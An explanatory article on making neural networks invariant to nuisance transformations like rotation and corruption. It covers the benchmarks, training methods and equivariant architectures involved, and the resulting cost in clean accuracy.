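# Training neural networks to ignore nuisance transformations, and what it costs in clean accuracy

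## What is a nuisance transformation, and how is its cost measured?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose it labels handwritten digits from 0 to 9. A 6 rotated by ten degrees still looks like a 6 to any reader, so the classifier should return the same label as before. Rotating it by 180 degrees makes it look like a 9, which changes the correct label. If the task were instead to tell handwritten digits from printed ones, neither rotation would change the correct label.

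A *nuisance transformation* is a change to an input that should not change the correct answer. Whether a change qualifies depends on the task. In digit recognition, for example, a half-turn does not qualify because it turns a 6 into a 9. Common nuisance transformations include slight rotation, blur, added noise, redoing a photograph in the style of a painting, and rewording a sentence. Ordinary networks make many more mistakes on inputs changed in these ways, and researchers have made the answers more stable by changing the architecture or the training. The resulting networks often do better on altered inputs, but the cost is that they sometimes lose accuracy on unaltered ones.

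### Definitions

Write x for an input, T for a transformation and f for the network, so that f(x) is the network's output. *Invariance* means that the output stays the same when the input changes:

f(Tx) = f(x)

"Output" can mean the top label or the whole list of class probabilities. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) use the stricter meaning in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, requiring every class probability to match.

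*Equivariance* is a looser property, and it usually concerns the features inside a network. The features may change, but only in a known way that matches the change to the input:

f(Tx) = T′f(x)

Here f stands for one layer or a stack of layers, and T′ is the matching change to the features. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter over the whole picture, so if the picture moves two pixels to the right, so does the map of filter responses. Invariance is the special case in which T′ leaves the features unchanged.

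The *orbit* of an input is the set of all versions of it that the transformations can produce. For quarter turns, the orbit of a picture has four members. For rotations by any angle, it contains the picture at every angle. Under either set of rotations, the orbit of a 6 contains something very like a 9.

Asking for invariance only to small rotations does not avoid this problem if the requirement covers every possible image. If f(Tx) = f(x) holds for every image x and every rotation T of up to 30 degrees, then six 30-degree rotations in a row turn a 6 into a 9 without changing the output. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, therefore require equal outputs only within a "transformation set", the versions of one image that actually occur in the data, and assume that the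 sets of different images do not overlap. People write 6s at a slant but seldom upside down, so the chain of small rotations stops before it reaches the 9.

Papers on this topic commonly report three kinds of accuracy. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on an untransformed test set from the same source as the original training data. *Shifted accuracy* is accuracy on test inputs that have been transformed or corrupted, or that come from a different source. *Worst-case accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every transformation tried.

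Worst-case accuracy is much the harshest of these measures. A network that misreads one of 775 versions of every digit has an average accuracy of 99.9% but a worst-case accuracy of zero. The usual test for small movements produces 775 versions by combining 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) used this grid to test a standard network on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image. The network's clean accuracy was 99% and its worst-case accuracy was 26%.

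Any measured worst-case accuracy is an upper estimate, since a more thorough search could find more failures. Grid search is fairly reliable. When Yang and colleagues tried about 7,500 versions per image instead of 775, accuracy fell only slightly. Following the gradient of the loss is less reliable, because Engstrom and colleagues found that this search often gets stuck and misses the damaging rotations. A worst-case accuracy based on gradient search alone is therefore likely to be too high.

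### Corrupted test sets

For blur, noise and weather, most researchers use ready-made test sets modelled on ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression) to the validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Each corruption has five severities, so ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C applies the same method to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Researchers may train on anything else, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions because the score would then overstate how well a network handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

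Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older convolutional network. For one type of corruption,

corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's)

and the *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of the 15 ratios, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

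Averaged over the severities, AlexNet gets 88.6% of images wrong under Gaussian noise and 56.5% wrong under changes of brightness, two of the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, has corruption errors of 80 and 57 on these two, so its error rates are about 71% (0.80 × 88.6) and 32% (0.57 × 56.5). If these were the only corruptions, its mCE would be (80 + 57) ÷ 2 = 68.5; over all 15 it is 76.7. This does not mean that the network gets 76.7% of the images wrong. Dividing by AlexNet's error rate also gives brightness more weight than Gaussian noise. One percentage point less error on brightness lowers that corruption error by about 1.8, while one point less on Gaussian noise lowers that corruption error by only 1.1.

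A network can lower its mCE by being more accurate on everything. To remove that effect, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a *relative* mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of clean images wrong and AlexNet 43.5%, but ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105, which means corruption raises its error slightly more than it raises AlexNet's. It is therefore nearly impossible to tell from mCE alone how much clean accuracy a network loses by learning invariance.

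The conventions vary, so comparing numbers across papers is risky. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) normalises by AlexNet's error on ImageNet-C but reports a plain average error on CIFAR-10-C. The standard ResNet-50 baseline has an mCE of 80.6 in *AugMix* but 76.7 in the original benchmark paper, even though its clean error is 23.9% in both. A possible reason is that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes.

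Corruption benchmarks also exist for three-dimensional shapes. A point cloud is a list of points in space, such as the output of a laser scanner, and ModelNet40 is a standard set of point clouds sampled from computer-designed objects in 40 classes. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) turned it into ModelNet40-C, again with 15 corruptions at five severities. Five alter the density of the points (by hiding part of the object, for instance), five add noise, and five are geometric, such as shearing. They limited rotations to 15 degrees so that people could still recognise the object, and left out shifts and changes of scale, which a simple normalisation step undoes. They report plain error rates, without dividing by AlexNet's. The similarly named ModelNet-C is a separate benchmark with seven corruptions, and it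 divides by the errors of a point-cloud network called DGCNN, as *Robustifying Point Cloud Networks by Refocusing* (2023) explains. The choice of baseline is a convention, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any other would do in place of AlexNet.

### Perfectly invariant and useless

A classifier that answers "7" to every input satisfies f(Tx) = f(x) for every T, including the half turn. Zhou and colleagues measure departures from invariance by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between a network's predictions before and after a transformation. The constant classifier scores zero, the best possible value. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, its clean, shifted and worst-case accuracy are all 10%, so it also shows no drop in accuracy.

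The corruption metrics behave the same way. A network that gave every ImageNet picture the same label would have a relative mCE of 0, the best value one could reasonably hope for, but its ordinary mCE would be about 129, far worse than AlexNet's. Any score based only on stability, or only on the gap between clean and corrupted error, can therefore reward a network that doesn't distinguish between classes. *Max-Margin Invariant Features from Transformed Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes the proper aim of pattern recognition as a representation that is invariant to changes within a class and still discriminates between classes.

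An average over all classes can also hide differences in invariance between them. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on randomly rotated Japanese characters, with 4,828 examples in the largest class and five in the smallest. The networks' predictions were fairly stable under rotation for the large classes and much less so for the small ones, even though rotation works the same way on every character. Showing the rare classes more often during training narrowed the gap but did not close it.

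### What a fair comparison requires

The cost of invariance is the clean accuracy of a network without the invariance minus that of a network with it. The difference is often one or two percentage points, and several ordinary features of an experiment can produce a difference that large on their own.

Methods being compared may differ in training budget. Engstrom and colleagues tried a method that draws ten random versions of each training picture and trains on the one with the highest loss. It takes about six times as long as standard training, so a baseline with the same number of passes through the data uses far less computation. In the ImageNet experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, AugMix and one rival method trained for 180 epochs (passes through the training data) while the other methods followed a standard schedule, so it is unclear how much of AugMix's good clean accuracy comes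 from the longer training. Yang and colleagues controlled for training budget more carefully by fixing the number of training steps for all methods. They also gave the baselines a second run with twice as many pictures per step and reported the better result.

Accuracy also depends on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end at different accuracies. One run of each network is not enough to tell whether a one-point drop in clean accuracy is a real effect or chance.

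The subtlest problem is using the test set to choose the epoch or settings. Test accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch, so reporting the best epoch overstates accuracy. Many methods also add to the training loss a penalty for inconsistent answers, scaled by a weight λ, and Yang and colleagues chose λ by worst-case accuracy on the test set. This probably favours the penalised methods a little in worst-case accuracy, since the methods without a penalty had no λ to tune. Yang and colleagues report that a wide range of λ values beat the unpenalised methods, so the choice is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

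The remedy is to make such choices on a third set of data, the validation set, which is used for nothing else. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for this purpose, including speckle noise and spatter. ModelNet40 has no validation set, only 9,843 shapes for training and 2,468 for testing, 12,311 in all. Anyone who wants to keep the best of several hundred epochs has to hold back some training shapes or else choose using the test set.

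### A corrected pipeline

It is usually hard to know how much this matters, because few researchers publish the same experiment done both ways. Luu, Luu and Thang (2026) did so in *GC-LIF*, using spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in all-or-nothing pulses. They built one whose architecture guarantees the same answer when its input is rotated 90 degrees, and compared it with a plain convolutional network, a plain spiking network and a non-spiking convolutional network with the same guarantee.

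Their preliminary experiments had no validation set. They trained each network on all the training data for 100 epochs and reported its highest test accuracy during training. In the final version, they held back a tenth of the training data, kept the checkpoint that did best on it, and evaluated that checkpoint on the clean test set and every rotated copy. Both versions average over four runs. Clean accuracy fell in all 16 combinations of network and dataset that they compared, by between 0.01 and 1.27 points, with a median of 0.62.

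Luu and colleagues attribute the drop to the upward bias from picking the best epoch on the test set. That bias surely explains part of the drop, but the final networks also trained on 10% fewer images, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Either way, the drop is about as large as many of the losses in clean accuracy that such experiments are meant to measure.

One might hope that the bias would cancel, since it inflates both networks in a comparison. It cancels only roughly. Subtracting the clean accuracy of the non-spiking network with the guarantee from that of the plain convolutional network gives the apparent cost of the guarantee, in percentage points:

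| Dataset | Preliminary pipeline | Final pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.05 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 2.74 | 2.27 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.04 | 0.12 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the cost turns into a small gain. Both figures are too uncertain to mean much, because they come from four runs. The 95% interval for the plain network on Fashion-MNIST is ±2.54 points. Of the four final costs, only the one on KMNIST is large enough that the two networks' intervals don't overlap.

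The old pipeline had also produced an impossible result. On KMNIST, the invariant spiking network scored 89.57% on upright characters and 80.41% on characters under random quarter turns, but a network that gives the same answer in all four orientations cannot lose nine points when the characters are rotated. The two scores had come from separately trained networks. A single checkpoint scored 88.30% on both.

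The rotated images introduced a further error. Rotating a square image by 45 degrees pushes its corners out of the frame, and the old code filled the gaps with a uniform border that upright images lacked, so the test measured the response to the border as well as to the rotation. Luu and colleagues then masked every image, upright or rotated, to the same central disc. For the non-spiking invariant network, trained on upright MNIST digits and tested at all eight multiples of 45 degrees, accuracy rose from 69.50% under the old pipeline to 87.88% under the new one. Separate runs that changed only the disc confirmed that the border caused most of the shortfall on MNIST, while on KMNIST it had lowered accuracy by less than four points.

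## How is invariance imposed on a network?

Methods that change only the training work for nearly any nuisance that a program can simulate, including blur and rewording, but they don't guarantee invariance on new inputs. Methods that change the network's computation can guarantee a stable output whatever the weights are, though mostly for transformations with a simple mathematical description, such as shifts and rotations.

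### Augmentation

*Augmentation* means training on transformed copies of the inputs with their original labels. Write y for the correct label and ℓ for the classification loss. This is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Training then minimises the average of

ℓ(f(Tx), y)

over the training inputs x and over random draws of T. Most pipelines draw one T each time an image comes up, so a training step costs about the same as before and a prediction costs exactly the same.

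Training on sampled transformations does not guarantee invariance. It lowers the average loss over those samples, which can stay low even if the network does badly at one rotation angle. Transformations outside the sampled range do not contribute to the loss.

### A penalty for disagreement

An *invariance penalty* compares the outputs directly. The general objective for one input is

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · D(f(x), f(Tx))

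where D is a distance between the outputs on two versions (or "views") of the input, and the *penalty weight* λ sets how much that distance counts against the classification loss. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. Some variants also apply the classification loss to Tx, which combines the penalty with augmentation.

Researchers have used several distances. The squared distance is

D = Σ (f_c(x) − f_c(Tx))²

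summed over the classes c. Yang and colleagues apply it to the logits, the raw scores that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities. If p and q are the class probabilities for x and Tx, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c)

Its value changes when p and q trade places. Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, therefore average it over both orders and over every pair of views. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence instead compares each view with the average of them all. For two views, with m = (p + q)/2,

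JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

AugMix uses a three-view version of the JS penalty, which compares the original photograph with two altered views. To make each altered view, Hendrycks and colleagues pass the photograph through three chains of one to three random operations, such as a slight rotation, blend the results with random weights, and blend that mixture with the original. The classification loss covers only the original, so the altered views affect training only through the penalty. KL has no upper limit, because q may give almost no probability to a class that p favours. With three views, JS cannot exceed log 3, about 1.10, because it measures how much seeing a label drawn from one view's probabilities helps identify that view.

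A penalty can also act on features. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, use

D = 1 − cos(z(x), z(Tx))

where z is the embedding, the list of features that the final linear layer reads, scaled to length one. They add three such terms for each point cloud, one for a random rotation, one for added noise and one for hiding part of the object, with λ = 0.5. Equal embeddings always give equal outputs, but two different embeddings can give the same output too, so this penalty is stricter than a penalty on the outputs.

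Each extra view needs its own pass through the network during training, but prediction takes no extra computation. The network would be invariant if the disagreement D were exactly zero for every possible input and view. A finite λ penalizes disagreement but doesn't guarantee that it reaches zero, and the penalty applies only to the training inputs.

The idea is more than thirty years old. Patrice Simard and colleagues introduced *tangent propagation* in the early 1990s, for networks that read handwritten digits. They penalised the rate at which the output changes as the transformation begins:

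D = ‖ d f(T_a x)/da ‖² at a = 0

where a is, for example, the angle of rotation. For a small angle, f(T_a x) − f(x) is roughly a times this derivative, so the squared distance above is roughly a² times the tangent penalty. Tangent propagation needs no sampled views, but it controls only very small changes. A network can have a zero derivative at every training image and still fail at 20 degrees.

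### Correct answers and equal answers

Augmentation trains a network to classify every view correctly, whereas a penalty on differences between its outputs trains it only to give the same answer for each view, even if that answer is wrong. If the network classifies both versions of a 6 as a 4, with the same probabilities, the penalty is zero but the augmentation loss is large.

The two overlap more than this suggests, because the average loss over views already contains a term for spread. Let p_k be the probability of the correct label on view k. Then

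average of −log p_k = −log(average p_k) + [log(average p_k) − average of log p_k]

The term in brackets is never negative, and it is zero only when every view gives the correct label the same probability. Augmentation therefore penalises disagreement between views, but only about the correct label and with a fixed weight. In a 1,000-class problem, the other 999 probabilities can vary from view to view without affecting this term.

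Botev and colleagues tested the effect of the spread term by training networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with 16 randomly cropped and flipped versions of each image at a time. Averaging the 16 losses gave 75.0% accuracy on ordinary test images. Averaging the 16 probabilities before taking the loss, which removes the bracketed term, gave 72.5%, less than the 74.1% from training on a single version. Averaging the logits gave 64.3%. Their explanation is that a few confident views can dominate the average, so training does little to correct the others. Adding a KL penalty with λ = 1 brought all three methods to about 76%, which supports that explanation. Crops and flips are mild nuisances, so this result is weak evidence about harsher ones.

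A small example shows how a penalty can go wrong. Suppose there are two classes, the first is correct, and a network gives (0.9, 0.1) on the original and (0.6, 0.4) on a rotated copy. The two losses are 0.105 and 0.511, so the augmentation loss is their average, 0.308, of which only 0.020 is spread. For the JS penalty, m = (0.75, 0.25) and

KL(p‖m) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.25) = 0.072

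KL(q‖m) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.25) = 0.054

JS = (0.072 + 0.054)/2 = 0.063

With the classification loss on the original only and λ = 12, the total is 0.105 + 12 × 0.0633 = 0.865. A network that outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every input has no penalty and a classification loss of log 2, or 0.693. This useless network has the lower total, even though the first network classifies both views correctly. The first network has the lower total only when λ is below about 9.3. Under augmentation alone, the useless network would have the higher loss, 0.693 compared with 0.308.

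A strong penalty does not necessarily ruin a network. Answering (0.9, 0.1) on both views would give a total loss of only 0.105, the lowest of all. The danger arises when the network can't give that answer, perhaps because it is early in training or because the transformation has destroyed the evidence, and a vague answer is the consistent one with the lowest loss. Botev and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed over a wide range of λ around 1 and fell when λ was very large. However, their λ weights KL, so it is on a different scale from a weight on JS. For the two outputs above, KL averaged over both orders is 0.269, more than four times the JS value, so a weight of 12 on JS acts roughly like a weight of 3 on KL.

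### Searching for the worst view

A randomly chosen view is seldom the most damaging one. A stronger penalty uses the view on which the outputs differ most:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max over T of D(f(x), f(Tx))

Trying every T at every training step is impractical, so Yang and colleagues use approximate searches. *Worst-of-k*, the random search that Engstrom and colleagues used, tries k versions of each image, usually ten. Gradient search starts from a random rotation and shift and takes five steps along the gradient. Either search can maximise D or the classification loss. These two objectives may pick different views, because the view with the highest D might be one that the network classifies correctly with unusually high confidence, which would give it a low loss.

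Yang and colleagues prove that if a family of networks includes every invariant function, then any network in it that exactly minimises the worst-case loss is invariant within each transformation set. In practice, training finds neither the exact minimum nor the exact worst view, so the theorem explains why searching for the worst view should help but guarantees nothing about a particular trained network.

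Worst-of-ten needs ten extra forward passes per image before the usual training step. Yang and colleagues report that using twenty took about three times as long and helped little. They found gradient search more efficient for training than worst-of-ten, which is surprising given how many damaging rotations it misses when used to test a network. Prediction again needs no extra computation.

### Building invariance into the architecture

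Taco Cohen and Max Welling extended the shift equivariance of ordinary convolution to rotations and reflections in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016). Their layers also apply each filter in every orientation produced by a chosen *group*, a set of transformations in which combining or undoing members always gives another member. Quarter turns form a group, and adding mirror images gives a larger group with eight orientations, so each filter produces eight maps. Turning the picture by 90 degrees turns the maps and reorders them in a fixed way, without creating new values. If the last layer takes the average or the maximum over all eight maps and all positions, the order no longer matters and the output is invariant.

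This invariance holds for every input, including kinds of image absent from the training data, but only for the chosen group of transformations. Yang and colleagues tested such a network on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts. Its clean accuracy was 93.4% and its worst-case accuracy was 16.9%, since exact invariance to a 90-degree turn does not guarantee invariance to a 10-degree one. Training and prediction both take more computation, because each filter has eight sets of responses.

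Training cannot break a network's equivariance if no setting of its weights does. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, checked this with networks that predict how three-dimensional objects move. After training with each of three optimisers, the *equivariance error*, the difference between f(Tx) and T′f(x), was at most about 0.000003, the software's numerical precision. An ordinary network had an error of 0.665. Starting an ordinary layer with symmetric weights is not enough to preserve equivariance. In a smaller test, Wang gave an ordinary linear layer exactly equivariant weights and trained it on noisy data from an equivariant rule, and the weights drifted away from symmetry.

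Another way to build in invariance is to give the network only quantities that the transformation leaves alone. Patel (2026), in *Exact SO(3)-Equivariant Isotropic Kernels for Rotation-Robust Neural Dynamics*, does this for a network that forecasts the flow of a fluid from velocities at scattered points. For each pair of neighbouring points, the network computes six numbers: the distance between the points, the speed at one of them, the size of the velocity difference, and three inner products between these directions and velocities. A rotation matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, so for any two vectors a and b

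(Ra)·(Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = a·b

and all six numbers stay the same when the whole scene rotates. Anything computed from them alone is invariant, whatever the weights. Patel's network needs to output a velocity change, which should rotate with the scene, so it uses the numbers as coefficients on vectors that themselves rotate.

This method needs only one pass and covers rotations by any angle, but it can discard information. The distances between points are the same in a left shoe and a right shoe, so a network given only distances cannot tell them apart. Some point-cloud networks measure distances and angles from local axes derived from neighbouring points, so noise in the points disturbs the axes. Chowdhury and colleagues link this to these networks' poor robustness to noise.

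### Averaging over the orbit

Any network can become invariant to a finite group if one runs it on every member of the orbit and averages the outputs:

F(x) = (f(T₁x) + … + f(T_Kx)) / K

If the input is already rotated by one of the T's, the same K versions appear in a different order, so F stays exactly the same. This holds for every input, but each prediction takes K times as much computation. The guarantee fails for a range such as −30 to 30 degrees, which is not a group. For an image already rotated by 20 degrees, the average would cover −10 to 50 degrees instead.

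Averaging also doesn't give exact invariance to all rotations in three dimensions. Wang averaged over 60 rotations, the largest finite rotation group in three dimensions that doesn't confine most of its rotations to a single axis, and adjusted for the rotation expected in the outputs. The equivariance error was still 0.012, against about 0.0000001 for an architecture with exact symmetry, and the measured compute per prediction rose 85-fold.

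The same averaging is common at test time with random crops and flips, and it works on networks trained in the usual way, without retraining. Botev and colleagues gained about two percentage points of accuracy or more by averaging over 16 versions of each CIFAR-100 image and eight of each ImageNet image. Because the versions are sampled at random, two copies of an image may get different answers, though averaging makes large differences less likely.

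### Canonicalization

*Canonicalization* uses a function c to move each input to a standard pose before the network f classifies it. The output f(c(x)) is invariant whenever c(Tx) = c(x). For a point cloud, c might find the direction of greatest spread and rotate the object until that direction is vertical. This takes one pass through the network plus a short calculation, and f can be any network.

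Canonicalization can be unstable for objects with no clear standard pose. A round tabletop spreads out equally in every horizontal direction, so a tiny change in the points can swing the chosen axis by 90 degrees. In Wang's tests, canonicalization was exact to numerical precision on typical shapes, and its error grew as the spreads in two directions became nearly equal. Even for the most nearly equal spreads Wang tested, the error was only 0.00005, but those inputs had no sensor noise. Chowdhury and colleagues found that, on noisy point clouds, canonicalization becomes less robust to noise, much as the invariant architectures do. A network can also learn to choose the pose, but then c(Tx) = c(x) holds only approximately.

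### How close does augmentation come to exact symmetry?

Wang measured this on a task with a perfectly symmetric answer. The task was to predict the output of a fixed, randomly chosen equivariant network, so rotating an input always rotated the correct answer. An equivariant network and an ordinary one trained on a quarter of a full turn of orientations, and another ordinary network trained on the same scenes rotated in every direction. Wang then compared each network's error on new orientations with its error on familiar ones, and measured the largest equivariance error relative to the size of the output. The figures come from five runs per network:

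| Network | Error ratio, 2D | Error ratio, 3D | Equivariance error, 2D | Equivariance error, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by construction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000002 |
| Ordinary, no augmentation | 67.3 | 950.9 | 1.40 | 1.22 |
| Ordinary, all rotations | 1.06 | 1.46 | 0.078 | 0.051 |

Augmentation removed nearly all of the loss on new orientations but did not make the network symmetric. At the worst rotation tried, the output was still off by 5 to 8% of its size. When Wang augmented with only part of the range of rotations, the equivariance error stayed at about 0.34 or higher, even with larger networks and up to 16 times more data. Wang acknowledges that the task favours the equivariant network, because the rule it had to learn was made of the same kind of layers.

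Patel found a similar pattern in forecasts of simulated fluids. Augmentation cut the equivariance error of an ordinary graph network from 0.163 to 0.090, whereas the two exact architectures scored below 0.000001. These figures are not comparable with Wang's, because Patel averages over rotations and scales the error differently. The difference had little practical effect. In the worst of 1,000 rotations, the augmented network's forecasting error was only 0.27% higher than in the original orientation. In that orientation, the ordinary network without augmentation forecast best, but the augmented network's error was only 0.6% higher and that of Patel's exact network 0.4% higher.

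The loss in clean accuracy can be much larger. *GINIO* (2026) tested networks that track a moving device from its motion sensors, including with the sensors remounted at two new angles. For an ordinary network, augmentation with all rotations cut the average position error on the new mounts from 8.15 to 0.58 metres, but raised it on the normal mount from 0.105 to 0.542 metres. A network with rotations built into its architecture had an error of 0.495 metres on the new mounts and 0.095 on the normal one, so it did at least as well as the better ordinary network in both cases, without the extra training data. Its error differed between the two new mounts (0.226 and 0.764 metres), which suggests that remounting changed more than the orientation.

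Augmentation also makes the internal layers of an image classifier only partly invariant. In *SEIS* (2026), augmentation raised an invariance score for the deepest layer of a ResNet-18 from about 0.28 to 0.41. It also raised the equivariance score of the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62, so the network kept more information about the transformation while becoming less sensitive to it.

An exact guarantee makes the error the same for every transformed version of an input, but not necessarily small. Wang trained two networks on 512 examples from a limited range of orientations and measured error on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting no change. The equivariant network had an error of 0.43 on both familiar and new orientations. An ordinary network with seven times as many parameters had an error of 0.22 on familiar orientations and 3.15 on new ones, so it would be the better choice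 if only accuracy on familiar orientations mattered.

That deficit need not come from the symmetry itself. In another of Wang's experiments, two objects exerted twisting forces on each other, and the correct rule was still exactly symmetric. On familiar orientations, the equivariant network had an error of 0.30, compared with 0.07 for the ordinary one. The rule required multiplying two vectors, which the equivariant layers could not do. Adding a layer that could closed about a quarter of the gap. Wang then skipped the stage that compresses each object into a short list of features and gave the full point positions to the same equivariant predictor. The error fell to about 0.003. Wang measured this error on the points rather than on the compressed features, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. It is still low enough to show that an exactly equivariant predictor could learn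 the rule and that most of the deficit came from the compression.

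## Why can invariance help on shifted data and hurt on ordinary data?

The main explanation is that a nuisance can predict the label in ordinary data and stop predicting it after a shift. Chairs in a furniture catalogue nearly always stand on their legs, so a classifier trained on the catalogue can use orientation as evidence. This works on other catalogue pictures but fails on a chair lying on its side. A network that ignores orientation can still recognize the fallen chair, but it has less evidence for identifying upright ones.

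### A worked example with two cues

Suppose a classifier must choose between two equally common labels, and each input contains two cues, each pointing to one of the labels. The *stable cue* points to the correct label 85% of the time in any data. The *nuisance cue* is right 95% of the time in ordinary data and 50% of the time after a shift, when it is no better than a coin toss. For a given label, the cues are independent, so whether one of them is wrong has no bearing on whether the other is. Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of inputs in each of the four possible cases:

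| Stable cue | Nuisance cue | Ordinary data | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 80.75% | 42.5% |
| wrong | right | 14.25% | 7.5% |
| right | wrong | 4.25% | 42.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.75% | 7.5% |

When the stable and nuisance cues disagree in ordinary data, the nuisance cue is right 77% of the time, so the best predictor for ordinary data always follows it. That predictor scores 95% on ordinary data and 50% after the shift. A predictor that must give the same answer when the nuisance cue flips can use only the stable cue, and it scores 85% on both. Invariance therefore lowers clean accuracy by 10 points and raises shifted accuracy by 35 points.

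Each predictor is the best possible under its own constraint, so neither more data nor a larger network would recover the 10 points. The better choice depends on the share of inputs in use that come from the shifted source. If that share is q, the ordinary predictor scores 95 − 45q percent, so the invariant one is better once q exceeds 10/45, or about 22%.

Invariance reduces accuracy on ordinary data less when the stable evidence is richer. With three independent stable cues, each right 85% of the time, the best ordinary predictor follows the nuisance cue unless all three stable cues contradict it. It scores 97.8% on ordinary data and 80.5% after the shift. The invariant predictor takes a majority vote of the stable cues and scores 93.9% on both. Invariance now lowers accuracy on ordinary data by less than four points and raises it on shifted data by about 13.

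### The right penalty depends on what causes what

In this example, one can impose invariance by flipping the nuisance cue and training the model to give the same answer. That is often impractical with text, since it is hard to write a program that reverses the sentiment of a product review and changes nothing else. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where each training example has a recorded nuisance Z but nobody can alter Z. It calls a predictor *counterfactually invariant* if its output would have been the same had Z been different and all else equal. Ordinary data can only show whether the predictor's outputs have certain statistical patterns that counterfactual invariance implies, and these patterns depend on the causal direction.

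A film reviewer's star rating causes the text, because the reviewer forms an opinion and then writes it down. When the label causes the input, the outputs of a counterfactually invariant predictor are independent of Z among examples with the same label. With "helpful" votes on a product review, the text causes the label instead. Suppose that Z and the votes also have a common cause, such as the type of product, because book reviewers are more cheerful and book buyers vote more often. Then the outputs must be independent of Z across all examples.

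Each pattern gives a training penalty. The *marginal* penalty measures how much the distribution of outputs differs between Z = 0 and Z = 1. The *conditional* penalty measures this difference within each label and adds up the results.

In the two-cue example, the marginal penalty does harm. Suppose the label causes the stable cue, and consider a predictor that follows only that cue. Among inputs with label 1, it answers 1 in 85% of cases whatever the nuisance cue is, so the conditional penalty is zero. Over all ordinary inputs, it answers 1 for 81.5% of those whose nuisance cue points to 1 and for 18.5% of the others, because the nuisance cue is correlated with the label. The marginal penalty is therefore positive even though the predictor is perfectly invariant. The network can reduce this penalty by relying less on the stable cue. It can also use the nuisance cue in reverse to cancel the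 correlation, but that makes it less invariant.

Veitch and colleagues saw both kinds of damage when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on Amazon clothing reviews. In one test, they altered the spelling of "the" and "a" in some reviews so that the spelling correlated with the review score. With the conditional penalty, changing the spelling flipped as few as 1.4% of the predictions. With the marginal penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and using that penalty to stabilize the predicted probabilities led to very low accuracy on ordinary reviews. In another test, the model predicted whether the product had a "clothing" tag, and the nuisance was the review's sentiment. There the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

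They also varied how strongly sentiment correlated with the label in the test data. Models trained without a penalty lost accuracy steeply as the correlation moved away from its training value, and on the helpfulness task they fell below chance. Models trained with the matching penalty lost much less accuracy but did somewhat worse on ordinary reviews, as expected from the two-cue example.

Invariance can also discard information that is useful everywhere. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. A helpfulness predictor that is counterfactually invariant to sentiment must ignore whatever detail the enthusiasm caused. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor is also the best choice against the worst possible shift if the association is purely spurious and some further conditions hold, but not in general.

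### When the transformation changes the correct label

A network that is invariant to half-turns must give a printed 6 and a printed 9 the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, turn this observation into a lower bound on error. An invariant network gives a single label to a whole orbit, so the best it can do is choose the label that covers most of the data there. The remaining data in the orbit is the *total dissent*. Write p(z) for the share of the data at input z and f(z) for its correct label. Then

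k(orbit) = min over labels y of [ the sum of p(z) over all z in the orbit with f(z) ≠ y ]

error rate ≥ the sum of k over all orbits

For continuous data, integrals replace the sums. As an example, two inputs that make up 30% and 40% of the data share an orbit but have different labels, and the remaining 30% lies in an orbit with only one label. Any invariant classifier then gets at least 30% of the data wrong. A flexible enough network can reach the bound exactly. Similarly, when the task is to predict a number, the mean squared error is at least the variance of the correct value within each orbit, averaged over orbits.

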